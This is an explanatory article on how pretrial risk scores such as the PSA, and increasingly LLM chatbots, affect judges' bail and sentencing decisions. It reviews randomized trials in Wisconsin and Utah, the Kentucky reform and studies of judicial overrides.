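# How Conversational AI Advice Affects Judges' Decisions

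## What counts as advice to a judge, and how is its influence measured?

Advice to a judge is any information or proposal that the judge receives before ruling and is free to reject. Much of it comes from people, such as prosecutors, defense lawyers and probation officers. For decades, some has also come from statistical tools that produce a risk score, which is a number or category that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. Some judges now also consult chatbots. These run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that learn from text to answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language.

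Researchers know far more about how the scores affect judges than about how the chatbots do. Most of this evidence comes from the United States, and much of it from pretrial hearings.

### The pretrial hearing

After an arrest, a court has to decide whether the person goes home or stays in jail until the case ends. This decision is separate from the question of guilt. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, or set bail, which is money the defendant puts up as collateral. According to *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), the court tries to protect the defendant's liberty while making sure that he or she comes to trial and commits no crime in the meantime. The judge therefore has to predict how a stranger will behave if released.

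Judges have little time to decide whether to release someone before trial. American jails book people more than 10 million times a year, and Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) write in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* that a first decision usually takes a few minutes. Stemen and Griffin, in *Some Observations*, timed hearings in four Illinois counties in June 2022 and found that they typically lasted four to six minutes. The next year, Illinois abolished cash bail and tightened the rules for keeping anyone in jail before trial. The median length of hearings where prosecutors sought detention then rose to between 10 and 30 minutes, depending on the county, while other hearings stayed about as short as before.

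APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page from an initiative that helps courts use pretrial tools, lists the information a judge can draw on, including the facts of the case, the strength of the evidence, the defendant's criminal record, family, work, housing and health, both sides' arguments and sometimes the views of victims. But much of this may never come up. Pierre Bergeron, a former appellate judge in Ohio who reviewed many bail decisions, says in The Bail Project's *When Judges Have Little Time and Less Data* that most of the time nobody introduces any evidence. The Bail Project campaigns on the issue and Bergeron speaks from one state, but the Illinois timings make his claim plausible.

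### From nine facts to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the two best-known tools for this decision. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions. Using official records, staff fill in nine facts about age, the current charge, past convictions and sentences, and past failures to come to court. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) excludes anything the defendant says in an interview and anything from the defendant's juvenile record.

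Each fact carries points, and the points differ by outcome. Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County*, print the full scheme as the county around Portland, Oregon, uses it. Take an invented defendant, aged 22, with another charge already pending, one earlier misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date in the past two years:

| Fact on record | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
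|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | none | 2 |
| Charge already pending | 1 | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 out of 7 | 7 out of 13 |
| Score on the six-point scale | 4 | 5 |

A separate sum produces a yes-or-no flag for violence. Anyone with the record and the table can repeat the whole calculation by hand.

The other famous tool, COMPAS, is a commercial product, and its owner, Equivant, publishes little about how it works. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on such tools, reports that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest it also uses something close to a weighted sum. The PSA's weights appear to be rounded results from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each fact raises the odds of an outcome. Most of the tools in use are older than the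 label "AI" suggests, though public debate tends to apply it to all of them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one case of modern machine learning in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

A recommendation is an action proposed to the judge. The PSA produces only scores, and a local committee, usually including judges, prosecutors and defense lawyers, turns them into recommendations by writing a grid that matches each pair of scores to a level of release. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains how to write one. In Multnomah County, the levels range from release with no conditions to weekly phone calls with a possible monthly visit in person. APPR's model grid does not include detention, because state and federal law determine who may be held. Many committees add exceptions to their grids, since a person with no record who is charged with a first-degree violent crime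 will score very low.

Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) point out in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* that two courts can therefore give the same defendant the same score but different recommendations. Judges who "reject the algorithm" are often rejecting the committee's grid, and may have no objection to how the score is calculated.

### How well the scores predict

The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen released defendant who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool gives 1.

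Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Newer local studies found similar AUCs. Lovins and Magnuson followed 7,077 people in Multnomah County and found 0.633 for missed court dates and 0.658 for new arrests. Severson and colleagues studied 10,872 felony cases from two districts of New Mexico and found 0.713 and 0.678 for the same outcomes. The violence flag was much less accurate, with an AUC of 0.584 in New Mexico and 0.524 in Multnomah County, which is barely better than chance. Multnomah County had already decided to keep the flag out of the report that judges see.

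These scores have real but modest predictive power. In Multnomah County, about 35% of defendants who scored 4 for missing court missed a date, and about 30% of those who scored 5 for new arrests were arrested again. The invented 22-year-old belongs to the second group, in which about seven in ten were not arrested again, but a judge who hears "five out of six" might well imagine a higher risk.

AUC measures only whether the tool ranks people in the right order. It doesn't measure whether a forecast of 10% comes true about 10% of the time. This property is called calibration, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report it. Missed court dates are a cleaner test of the forecasts than arrests, because an arrest reflects what the police did as well as what the defendant did.

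### Advice in conversation

A judge using the PSA gets answers to the same two or three questions about every defendant, based on the same nine facts. A judge who consults an LLM chooses both the question and the information to provide. The question can be narrow, such as what a statute requires before a court may deny bail, or it can cover the whole case, such as whether the defendant should go home. The information can be a one-line summary or the full police report.

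An LLM gives conversational advice when it answers a judge's questions in prose, usually with reasons, and the judge can follow up. The judge can object, supply a fact, ask for the opposing argument, and then ask for a draft order. The most extreme case is substantive delegation, where the judge asks the LLM to assess the right outcome or write the reasoning, with little input of his or her own.

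Some of these features look like improvements, because a judge can check a chatbot's reasons but has none to dispute when given only a score of 5. But they also make the advice harder to study. The PSA gives two defendants with the same record the same score, whoever the judge is, while a chatbot may give different answers to two judges who describe the same case in different words, or to one judge who asks twice.

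There also isn't always an outcome to check the answer against. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose risk scores as their test case partly because missed court dates provide a clear benchmark, while the legal correctness of an opinion is very hard to measure. A researcher can compute an AUC for an LLM's forecasts of missed court dates, but not for its reading of a bail statute.

### Three questions about any tool

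People arguing about algorithms in court often conflate questions that need separate evidence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish three: whether the tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges do, and whether judges decide better when they have it.

A tool can predict fairly well without doing better than an experienced judge. Even if it does better, it won't change decisions if the judge ignores it, and it might make them worse if judges follow it in the wrong cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi borrow a comparison with drug trials, in which a compound must first prove safe, then do better than a placebo or the current treatment, and then help patients at scale.

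We can use the AUCs above to answer only the first question. The second is hard to answer for two reasons. One is that judges have information that the tool lacks, since they may notice remorse or a gang tattoo that isn't in any database, though they also notice irrelevant things and get tired. The other is that nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the record can't show whether the judge was right to jail them.

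The best-known attempt to get around this is a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which used courts' random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its simulations showed that letting a machine-learning model make release decisions could cut crime, chiefly missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or cut jailing by up to 41.9%. But the simulations assumed that the model makes the decisions, which is not how any court works.

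Green and Chen's experiment shows that there can be a gap between the answers to the second question and the third. They built a risk score with an AUC of 0.67, typical of real tools, and asked 554 people recruited online to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested. Participants who saw the score predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the score by itself. Because the participants were laypeople working outside a courtroom, the size of the gap is weak evidence about judges.

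### Agreement and influence

The third question turns on what the advice changed, and the easiest figure to collect does not show that. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations and a judge's rulings match 70 of them. That is agreement: the decision fits the advice, for whatever reason. Now suppose the same judge, with no tool in the room, would have ruled the same way in 65 of those cases. The tool has shifted agreement by only 5 cases in 100. Influence is this difference, between the decision made with the advice and the one that the judge would have made without it. (Strictly, 5 is a net figure. The tool may have won the judge over in 8 cases and put the judge off in 3.)

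We should expect judges to agree with the PSA often without being influenced much by it because, according to APPR, it uses the same information that judges normally consider. For example, four missed court dates would raise a defendant's risk score and would also worry a judge who hadn't seen the score.

Evidence cited by critics of the tools has the same problem. The news organization ProPublica investigated COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, and found that higher scores were associated with slightly longer stays in jail before trial, but it cautioned that there could be many reasons for this besides judges being swayed. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, who defend pretrial tools, quote that caution and rightly conclude that learning what a tool does requires comparing decisions made with it to decisions made without it. The same standard applies to evidence in the tools' favor. A court's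 report that its judges "follow the tool" in most cases doesn't show that the tool affects their decisions, because they might have decided the same way without it.

Judges' stated reasons also don't establish whether advice changed their decisions. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, Stemen and Griffin found that judges who explained their bond decisions before the 2023 reform most often mentioned the risk score and whether the defendant was on parole or probation. But a judge can cite a score that only confirmed a decision already made.

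The cleanest way to measure a score's influence is to choose at random which cases come with one, as researchers did in a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. If they can't randomize, they can compare a court before and after it adopts a tool, but something else may have changed in the same year. In Illinois, a single reform changed much else besides the use of a tool.

### How far a judgment moves

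Counting matches also misses partial movement. Suppose a judge would have set bail at $10,000 but sets it at $2,000 after seeing a recommendation to release the defendant without bail. The court's statistics will list this as an override, a decision that departs from the recommendation, even though the advice lowered bail by $8,000.

Psychologists capture this with the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person then moves:

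weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

For the bail example, that is (2,000 − 10,000) ÷ (0 − 10,000), or 0.8. A weight of 0 means the judge kept the first estimate, 1 means the judge adopted the advice, and a negative weight means the judge moved away from it. If the first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. If the two are very close, a small change in the judge's estimate produces a very large weight.

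Green and Chen used a close variant of this measure. Their participants gave no first estimate, so for each defendant they took the difference between the average prediction of people who had seen the score and that of people who had not, and expressed it as a fraction of the gap between the unaided average and the score. They excluded 112 of their 500 defendants from the calculation because the score and the unaided average were less than five percentage points apart. The group version has a clear advantage for research on courts. People who must first write down an estimate may feel bound to defend it, whereas judges in real hearings receive the score with the case file and don't record an estimate first.

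The formula fits chatbots less well because it needs numbers. It works when a judge chooses a sentence in months, consults an LLM and then chooses again. If the LLM instead supplies reasoning that ends up in the ruling, there is no numerical difference to measure, so researchers have to compare whole decisions or texts.

### Relying on advice too much or too little

Whether a weight of 0.8 is appropriate depends on the advice. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Both terms assume that someone can tell whether the advice is right, which takes some care with risk scores. If a tool puts a defendant's risk of not returning to court at 30% and the defendant doesn't return, that doesn't make the score wrong, because three in ten such defendants are expected not to return. Researchers therefore pick a cutoff, classify everyone above it as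 high risk, and count errors over many cases. Where to put the cutoff is a choice about values, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress, because a lower cutoff means jailing more people who would have returned and a higher one means releasing more who will not. Wrong advice from an LLM is sometimes much easier to identify, such as when it cites a precedent that does not exist.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other information, is one route to over-reliance. Green and Chen describe two forms of it. An error of omission is failing to notice that the system has gone wrong, and an error of commission is following the system without considering information that contradicts it. A judge who never learns that a clerk typed in the wrong birth date makes the first kind of error. A judge makes the second kind by ordering weekly monitoring because that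 is the grid's output, without considering a letter on the desk showing that the defendant missed court because of a hospital stay.

Rubber-stamping goes further, and means signing a decision that someone or something else has in effect made. It can happen even when the advice is good. It is very hard to detect from results, because a judge who studies the file and agrees with the recommendation produces the same order as one who never opened it. A record of the judge's reasoning could distinguish the two. But before the reform in Illinois, judges in the four counties that Stemen and Griffin watched announced between 49% and 88% of their bond decisions without giving any reason.

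## How far do risk scores change judges' decisions?

In randomized trials in Wisconsin and Utah, judges who saw the PSA agreed with its recommendation in about six more cases per hundred than judges who did not. The change was larger in Kentucky, where the state began recommending release to judges who already had the scores. But averages can hide shifts in opposite directions, and in several places the effect wore off.

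### The score shown or withheld

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe was the first randomized trial of a risk score in real court hearings. It ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered each case as it arrived, and court staff calculated the PSA for every one. Only in even-numbered cases did the judge receive a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal record behind them. The judge's main choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go home on a signed promise to return.

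The first analysis covers the trial's first 12 months and counts each of 1,891 defendants once. The judge gave signature bonds to 705 of the 943 defendants whose scores the judge did not see, and to 705 of the 948 whose scores the judge saw. Imai and colleagues concluded that the PSA had little overall effect on the decisions.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, took a slightly updated version of the same data and compared each decision with the recommendation that the county's grid produced, whether or not the judge saw it:

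| Grid recommended | Judge ordered | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the true increase is probably between about 2 and 10 points. Because the printouts were randomly assigned to cases, this increase measures their influence. It is small compared with the total agreement.

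When the grid's recommendation differed from the judge's decision, the recommendation was usually harsher. In 195 cases decided without the printout, the grid recommended cash bail and the judge ordered a signature bond. The reverse happened in 89.

### Two shifts that canceled out

The same table shows that the judge issued 705 signature bonds both with and without the PSA printout because the printout made the judge more lenient with some defendants and harsher with others. Among defendants for whom the grid recommended a signature bond, the share who got cash bail fell from 15% to 11% when the judge saw the printout. Among those for whom it recommended cash bail, the share rose from 43% to 52%.

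Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern when they sorted cases by score in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. They used all 2,262 arrests with usable data from the first year, including repeat arrests of the same person. When the judge saw the PSA, defendants who scored 2 or 3 for risk of a new arrest got signature bonds more often, and those who scored 4, 5 or 6 got them less often.

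Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report the final results for all 30 months in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They call the changes statistically significant but modest. In their example, 45% of defendants who scored 5 for a new arrest got signature bonds with the PSA, compared with 58% without it. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19% to 30%. A 13-point drop is not so modest for this group, but the group is too small to change the county's average much.

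Seeing the PSA may also have shifted judges' decisions in opposite directions for women and men. In Imai and colleagues' data, the share of women who got signature bonds rose from 79% to 84% when the judge saw the PSA, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. They call this evidence only suggestive. With 400 women in the data, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

Greiner and colleagues also report that the PSA cut the variation in bail amounts by about half, which they take as a sign of greater consistency. I would not put much weight on this.

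The difference is in the variance of bail amounts, which squares each amount's distance from the average, so a few very large bails can change it a lot. Bail in the county ranged from nothing to $1 million, and two extra $1 million bails in the group without the PSA would be enough to produce the whole difference.

### Mostly one court commissioner

Accounts of the trial differ on how many judges took part. Ben-Michael and colleagues write as if there was a single judge, while Danser and colleagues refer to "Commissioners", the judicial officers who run first hearings in Dane County. Greiner and colleagues, who sat in on hearings, report that several people could preside but that Commissioner Jason Hanson heard "the overwhelming majority" of the cases. The trial therefore gives a fairly precise estimate of how he responded to the PSA, and much weaker evidence about anyone else. *Evaluating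 Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) addresses this problem by replacing the original decisions with those of simulated judges who respond differently to the tool, to see how the estimated average effect changes.

Hanson told the researchers that the PSA was "the best tool I have", and he often asked the lawyers to explain why their proposals differed from the printout. He also said that he became better at guessing the withheld scores as he got used to the PSA. If he guessed well, the tool influenced some of the cases that were supposed to be decided without it, and the trial understates its effect. Researchers could avoid this by randomizing whole courts instead of cases, but they would need many courts.

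Some of the PSA's influence on Hanson may also have come through the lawyers' requests. Both sides received the printout when he did, and he ordinarily ordered a signature bond if the prosecutor agreed to one.

### Different decisions, same results

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the PSA made decisions more accurate. They counted two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or is arrested, and setting cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. The second error can't be observed directly, but randomization means that, apart from chance, both groups contain the same share of people who would do neither if released on a signature bond. If fewer of these people appear among those released that way in one group, more of them must have been given cash bail in that group.

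In Imai and colleagues' counts, for example, 51.6% of all defendants got a signature bond and came to court without the PSA, compared with 51.1% with it. This implies that unnecessary cash bail rose by about 0.6 points, based on the unrounded shares. The share who got a signature bond and then missed court rose by 0.2 points. Total errors therefore rose by about 0.8 points, which is well within what chance would produce.

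Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's errors, whether measured by missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. They also estimated that following the grid alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. An LLM used in the judge's place also classified defendants less accurately than the judge did.

The full trial showed no benefit in outcomes either, a result Hanson had told the researchers in 2019 he would be "astonished" by. Danser and colleagues found that 28% of defendants in the PSA group were arrested again, compared with 27% in the other group, and found no significant differences in missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial fairness.

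Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have separated risky from safe defendants very well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only somewhat more often than people with low ones. They also suggest that the type of bail may have hardly mattered, because they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even a perfect score could have prevented little crime by changing the bail decision, and the lack of change in outcomes isn't evidence that the judge ignored the advice.

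### Utah: a more lenient tool

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, with 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah. Judges made the first bail decision from files on a screen, with no hearing and no lawyers. They saw the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account (usually a paragraph or two), and whatever criminal record they chose to look up. For a random half of defendants, they also saw the PSA.

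Judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they did not have the PSA and 23.6% when they did. With samples this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Judges' decisions matched the recommendation about 42% of the time without the PSA and 48% with it.

The PSA pushed Utah's judges towards leniency. Utah's grid recommended release without cash bail for about two-thirds of defendants, while judges working without the grid released fewer than one in five. In Dane County, the grid's recommendations were harsher than the judge's own decisions. The scoring is the same in both places, but the local grids and the judges' habits differ, so whether the PSA makes judges harsher or more lenient depends on where it is used.

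With the PSA printout, agreement with the grid rose by about as much in Utah as in Dane County, even though Utah's judges had very little else to read and started much further from the grid. Whether the PSA improved the Utah decisions depends on values. Imai and colleagues show that the more harm one attributes to cash bail itself, the stronger the case for the decisions made with the PSA.

### Kentucky: the recommendation by itself

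In both trials, judges received the scores and the recommendation together, so the results can't show which of them mattered. A reform in Kentucky makes it possible to separate the two. Judges there already had a prediction of low, moderate or high risk for each defendant. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation to set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, without changing how risk was calculated.

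Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reasons that the recommendation gave judges no new information, because it followed directly from a risk level they could already see. If it changed their decisions, it must have done so by some means other than informing them.

Albright first compared the change in decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no new recommendation. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% in relative terms. Albright then looked at defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk, who are nearly alike except that only those below the line got the recommendation. Judges could already see the risk labels before June 2011, so decisions on the two sides of the line already differed, and Albright measured how much that difference grew. This gave an increase of about 40%.

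The policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some may have ignored until then, so the recommendation may not explain the whole change in decisions. To estimate how often judges had already used the levels, Albright compared decisions on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, before and after the reform. The recommendation is the same on both sides of that line, so any jump in decisions there must come from the label. The comparison suggested that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased decisions without money bail by 30% to 40% for defendants near the line. It even raised the rate by about 15 percentage points for people facing misdemeanor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious to any judge.

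Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. The results fit this explanation, but they would also fit judges simply doing what the state evidently wanted. The evidence that recommendations do more than supply information is much stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation of what else they do.

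The Kentucky figures look far larger than those from the trials partly because they are relative changes, while the trial figures are in percentage points. Utah's rise from 18.3% to 23.6% is 5.3 percentage points, or a relative increase of 29%, which is close to the bottom of Albright's range.

Albright also cites work by David Hausman on US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their software. The software's predictions changed at the same time, so we can't attribute the drop to that removal alone. Immigration officers, not judges, made these decisions.

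### Effects that wear off

Megan Stevenson was the first to study the Kentucky reform, in 2018, and examined its overall effect. Stevenson found that judges clearly changed how they set bail, but that the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and that the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. This is compatible with Albright's result, because some defendants who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and gone home anyway, and others stayed in jail for different reasons.

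When a large Texas county adopted a risk assessment policy overnight, bonds that required no money rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months.

In Virginia, judges receive risk scores when they sentence people for certain nonviolent felonies. The aim is to steer those at low risk away from prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores led to longer sentences for defendants who scored high and shorter ones for those who scored low. But they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Judges were also lenient with young defendants, although youth raises the risk score. A later study of Virginia by Ho and co-authors found that judges were less willing to follow a recommendation for an alternative to prison when the defendant was Black.

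These histories are a reason to be cautious about estimates from a tool's first months. A judge may follow a new tool because of recent training or official attention, and the influence of both tends to fade.

### Comparing many courts and many judges

Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 studies of what happened after courts and other agencies adopted risk tools, and found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration and similar placements. That ratio corresponds to a fall in the share of people locked up from 50% to about 39%, or from 20% to about 14%. This is a bigger effect than the trials suggest, but Viljoen and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence as low. Places that adopt a risk tool often do so as part of a wider effort to jail fewer people. Dane County, for example, also shortened the wait for a first hearing and began sending text reminders of court dates.

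*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, RAND, 2024) compared judges who all had the same kind of tool. When the tool recommended release, 15% of the judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who often followed it released more than three times as many defendants as those who rarely did, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups had the same recidivism rate. Racial disparities in detention were also smaller where judges followed the tool more.

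Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the reluctant judges followed the tool's recommendations more often, more people could go home without harming public safety. The comparison supports the view that these judges could safely release more people, but it is weaker evidence of the tool's influence, because a judge who was already lenient will agree with most recommendations to release.

### Laypeople with a risk score

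Laboratory studies give researchers more control, but the participants are not judges. Nina Grgić-Hlača, Christoph Engel and Krishna Gummadi asked laypeople to predict whether real defendants would reoffend, with or without a machine's prediction. The advice had only a small effect, mostly moving participants towards predicting that the defendant would not reoffend. Participants followed the advice more when they were paid to follow it, but not when they were paid for accuracy or told after each case whether the machine had been right.

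That last result fits Albright's argument that incentives can change people's decisions when information doesn't. Like Green and Chen's participants, whose predictions were less accurate than the score they were shown, these laypeople didn't use helpful advice.

### Does a small effect rule out automation bias?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This seems right as a summary of the averages, but the evidence doesn't support the conclusion that judges are not prone to automation bias.

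The averages include many cases in which the judge would have agreed with the advice anyway. In Dane County, the judge would have agreed with the grid in about 70% of cases without seeing it, so seeing it could increase agreement only in the other 30%. The gain of 5.6 points equals nearly one in five of those cases. The same calculation for Utah gives about one in ten.

Advice can do harm even when the error rate doesn't change. When there are only two possible decisions and one of them turns out to be right, every changed decision goes either from wrong to right or from right to wrong. If the total number of errors stays the same, the PSA must have worsened as many decisions as it improved. The Dane County data can't exclude this, but they can't establish it either, because the margin of error on the raw counts is about 7 points in either direction, more than the whole shift in agreement.

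A proper test of automation bias would show what judges do when the advice is wrong, but none of these trials included deliberately faulty scores. The closest evidence comes from older sentencing guidelines, which recommend a sentence based on a worksheet. Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommendation, an error that checking the arithmetic would have exposed. Albright reports that recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low affected the sentences judges imposed.

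The evidence is also narrow, since all the field studies with usable numbers come from the United States and the most closely studied trial depends mainly on one commissioner who liked the tool. RAND's figures show that judges can differ a lot even with the same kind of advice. An average effect of five or six points could come from a courthouse where every judge gives the score a little weight, or one where most judges ignore it and a few always follow it.

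## Why do judges override risk scores, and are they right to?

In the most thorough study of overrides, which covers 62 judges in one American city, about nine in ten judges predicted misconduct worse than the risk score did, and about one in ten did better. Judges also override scores for reasons other than prediction, such as fear of blame. Whether those reasons are good depends partly on what the law lets a judge consider.

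### The outcomes nobody sees

An override that wrongly sends someone to jail stays hidden because nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. But when a judge releases someone against the tool's advice and the police arrest that person a week later, the arrest goes into the court's files and perhaps into the newspapers.

Researchers can't solve this problem by studying only defendants who were released. Judges might jail the few low-scoring defendants who have threatened a witness, a fact the score leaves out. The low scorers they release would then be safer than low scorers in general, and a researcher who looked only at them would overrate the tool.

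Guessing at the missing outcomes doesn't help much either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, first assumed that every jailed defendant would have behaved well if released, and then that every one would have behaved badly. The share of judges who did worse than the tool ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

The way courts schedule judges offers a better solution. In many cities, the judge on duty hears whatever cases come in during the shift, so chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets. Two judges who work similar shifts therefore see defendants who are alike on average, even in ways that aren't recorded in any database. If one judge releases 95% of defendants and the other releases 75%, the lenient judge's cases show roughly what would have happened if the strict judge had released more people.

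### New York's judges and a machine-learning model

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied this idea to New York City. They trained a machine-learning model on the age, current charge and criminal record of people arrested there between 2008 and 2013, then compared the model's ranking of defendants with the judges' decisions. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would miss court, so "crime" in the study's main results means a missed court date.

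In the 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues describe a test that avoids guessing, for which they sorted judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient judges release many people whom a stricter judge would jail, and the court knows what those people went on to do. A stricter judge who ranks defendants well should jail the riskiest of them first.

New York's stricter judges did not jail the riskiest defendants first. The second most lenient group of judges could have drawn all the extra defendants it jailed from the riskiest 12%, but only a third came from there. Stricter judges jailed 13 more defendants per hundred than the most lenient group and cut crime by 18.7%. They could have achieved the same cut by jailing only 6.3 more per hundred if they had followed the order of the model's risk predictions.

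The study is best known for estimating that crime could fall by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. These estimates come from a more ambitious simulation in which the model decides every case. They need a stronger assumption because the model would release some people whom the judges jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records. This treats two people with the same record as equally risky, even if the judge saw something in court that made one of them look worse. The results were similar when they assumed that such unrecorded information mattered a great deal, which makes the estimates more credible but can't confirm them.

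Kleinberg and colleagues say they are measuring the scope for improvement and aren't proposing to replace judges. The judges they studied already received a recommendation from a local nonprofit, based on six questions such as whether the defendant had a phone and an address in the area. In a national dataset of 151,461 felony defendants, the potential gains were smaller, at 18.8% less crime or 24.5% less jailing.

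Kleinberg and colleagues then looked for the source of the judges' errors. They trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior, and simulated releasing defendants in order of their predicted chance of release. The simulated decisions were better than the judges' actual ones.

Whatever led New York's judges to depart from their own habits, whether a defendant's appearance or the judge's mood, made their decisions worse on average. This is surprising because judges see the defendant as well as everything in the file, and that extra information should help.

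### Sixty-two judges who could see the score

New York's judges never saw the model's predictions, so we can learn little from their errors about what happens when a judge reads a score and rejects it. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had a score, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

The city's tool resembles the PSA. It scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for the roughly 16% of defendants who scored 6 for new arrest, and release for the rest, sometimes with regular check-ins.

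The judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing. But they clearly paid attention to it, because the share of defendants released dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the threshold where the recommendation changes from release to detention.

Judges can disagree with the tool in two ways. A judge may accept the tool's ranking of who is riskiest but think the city should jail fewer people, which is a disagreement about values. Or the judge may think the ranking is wrong, which researchers can test. Angelova and colleagues isolate this second disagreement by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For a judge who released 90% of defendants, they ask how much misconduct there would have been if the judge had released the 90% with the lowest scores. Misconduct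 means missing court or getting arrested again before the case ends.

To answer this, they need to know how many low scorers would have misbehaved if all of them had gone home. An invented example with three judges shows how they estimate it:

1. Take only the defendants who score below some cutoff. Judge A releases 80% of them, and 11% of those released misbehave. Judge B releases 90%, and 12% misbehave. Judge C releases 98%, and 12.8% misbehave.
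2. Because chance decided who got which judge, the three groups are alike on average. Draw a line through the three points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. It reaches 13%, which is the estimate for releasing everyone below the cutoff.
3. Repeat this for other cutoffs to estimate how the tool would perform at each release rate.
4. Compare each judge's actual misconduct rate with the tool's estimated rate at that judge's own release rate.

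The line usually doesn't have to extend very far, because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score.

### Nine in ten did worse than the tool

The defendants the judges released misbehaved 2.4 percentage points more often than those the tool would have released, a relative increase of about 15%. After allowing for chance variation between judges, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random.

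The comparison with the tool is much more precise than the comparison with the lottery. The 90% estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true share is probably above 78%. The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%.

The lottery result also implies, oddly, that the judges jailed people who were much less likely to misbehave than the ones they released. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if all had been released, while 15.9% of those actually released did. Since judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved.

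This is hard to believe of a group that includes nearly half of the defendants with the highest score. The margin of error on the 14.7% is about two points either way, so the risk among jailed defendants could be as high as 21%. We should therefore be fairly confident that most of these judges ranked defendants less accurately than the tool, but much less confident that they did worse than chance.

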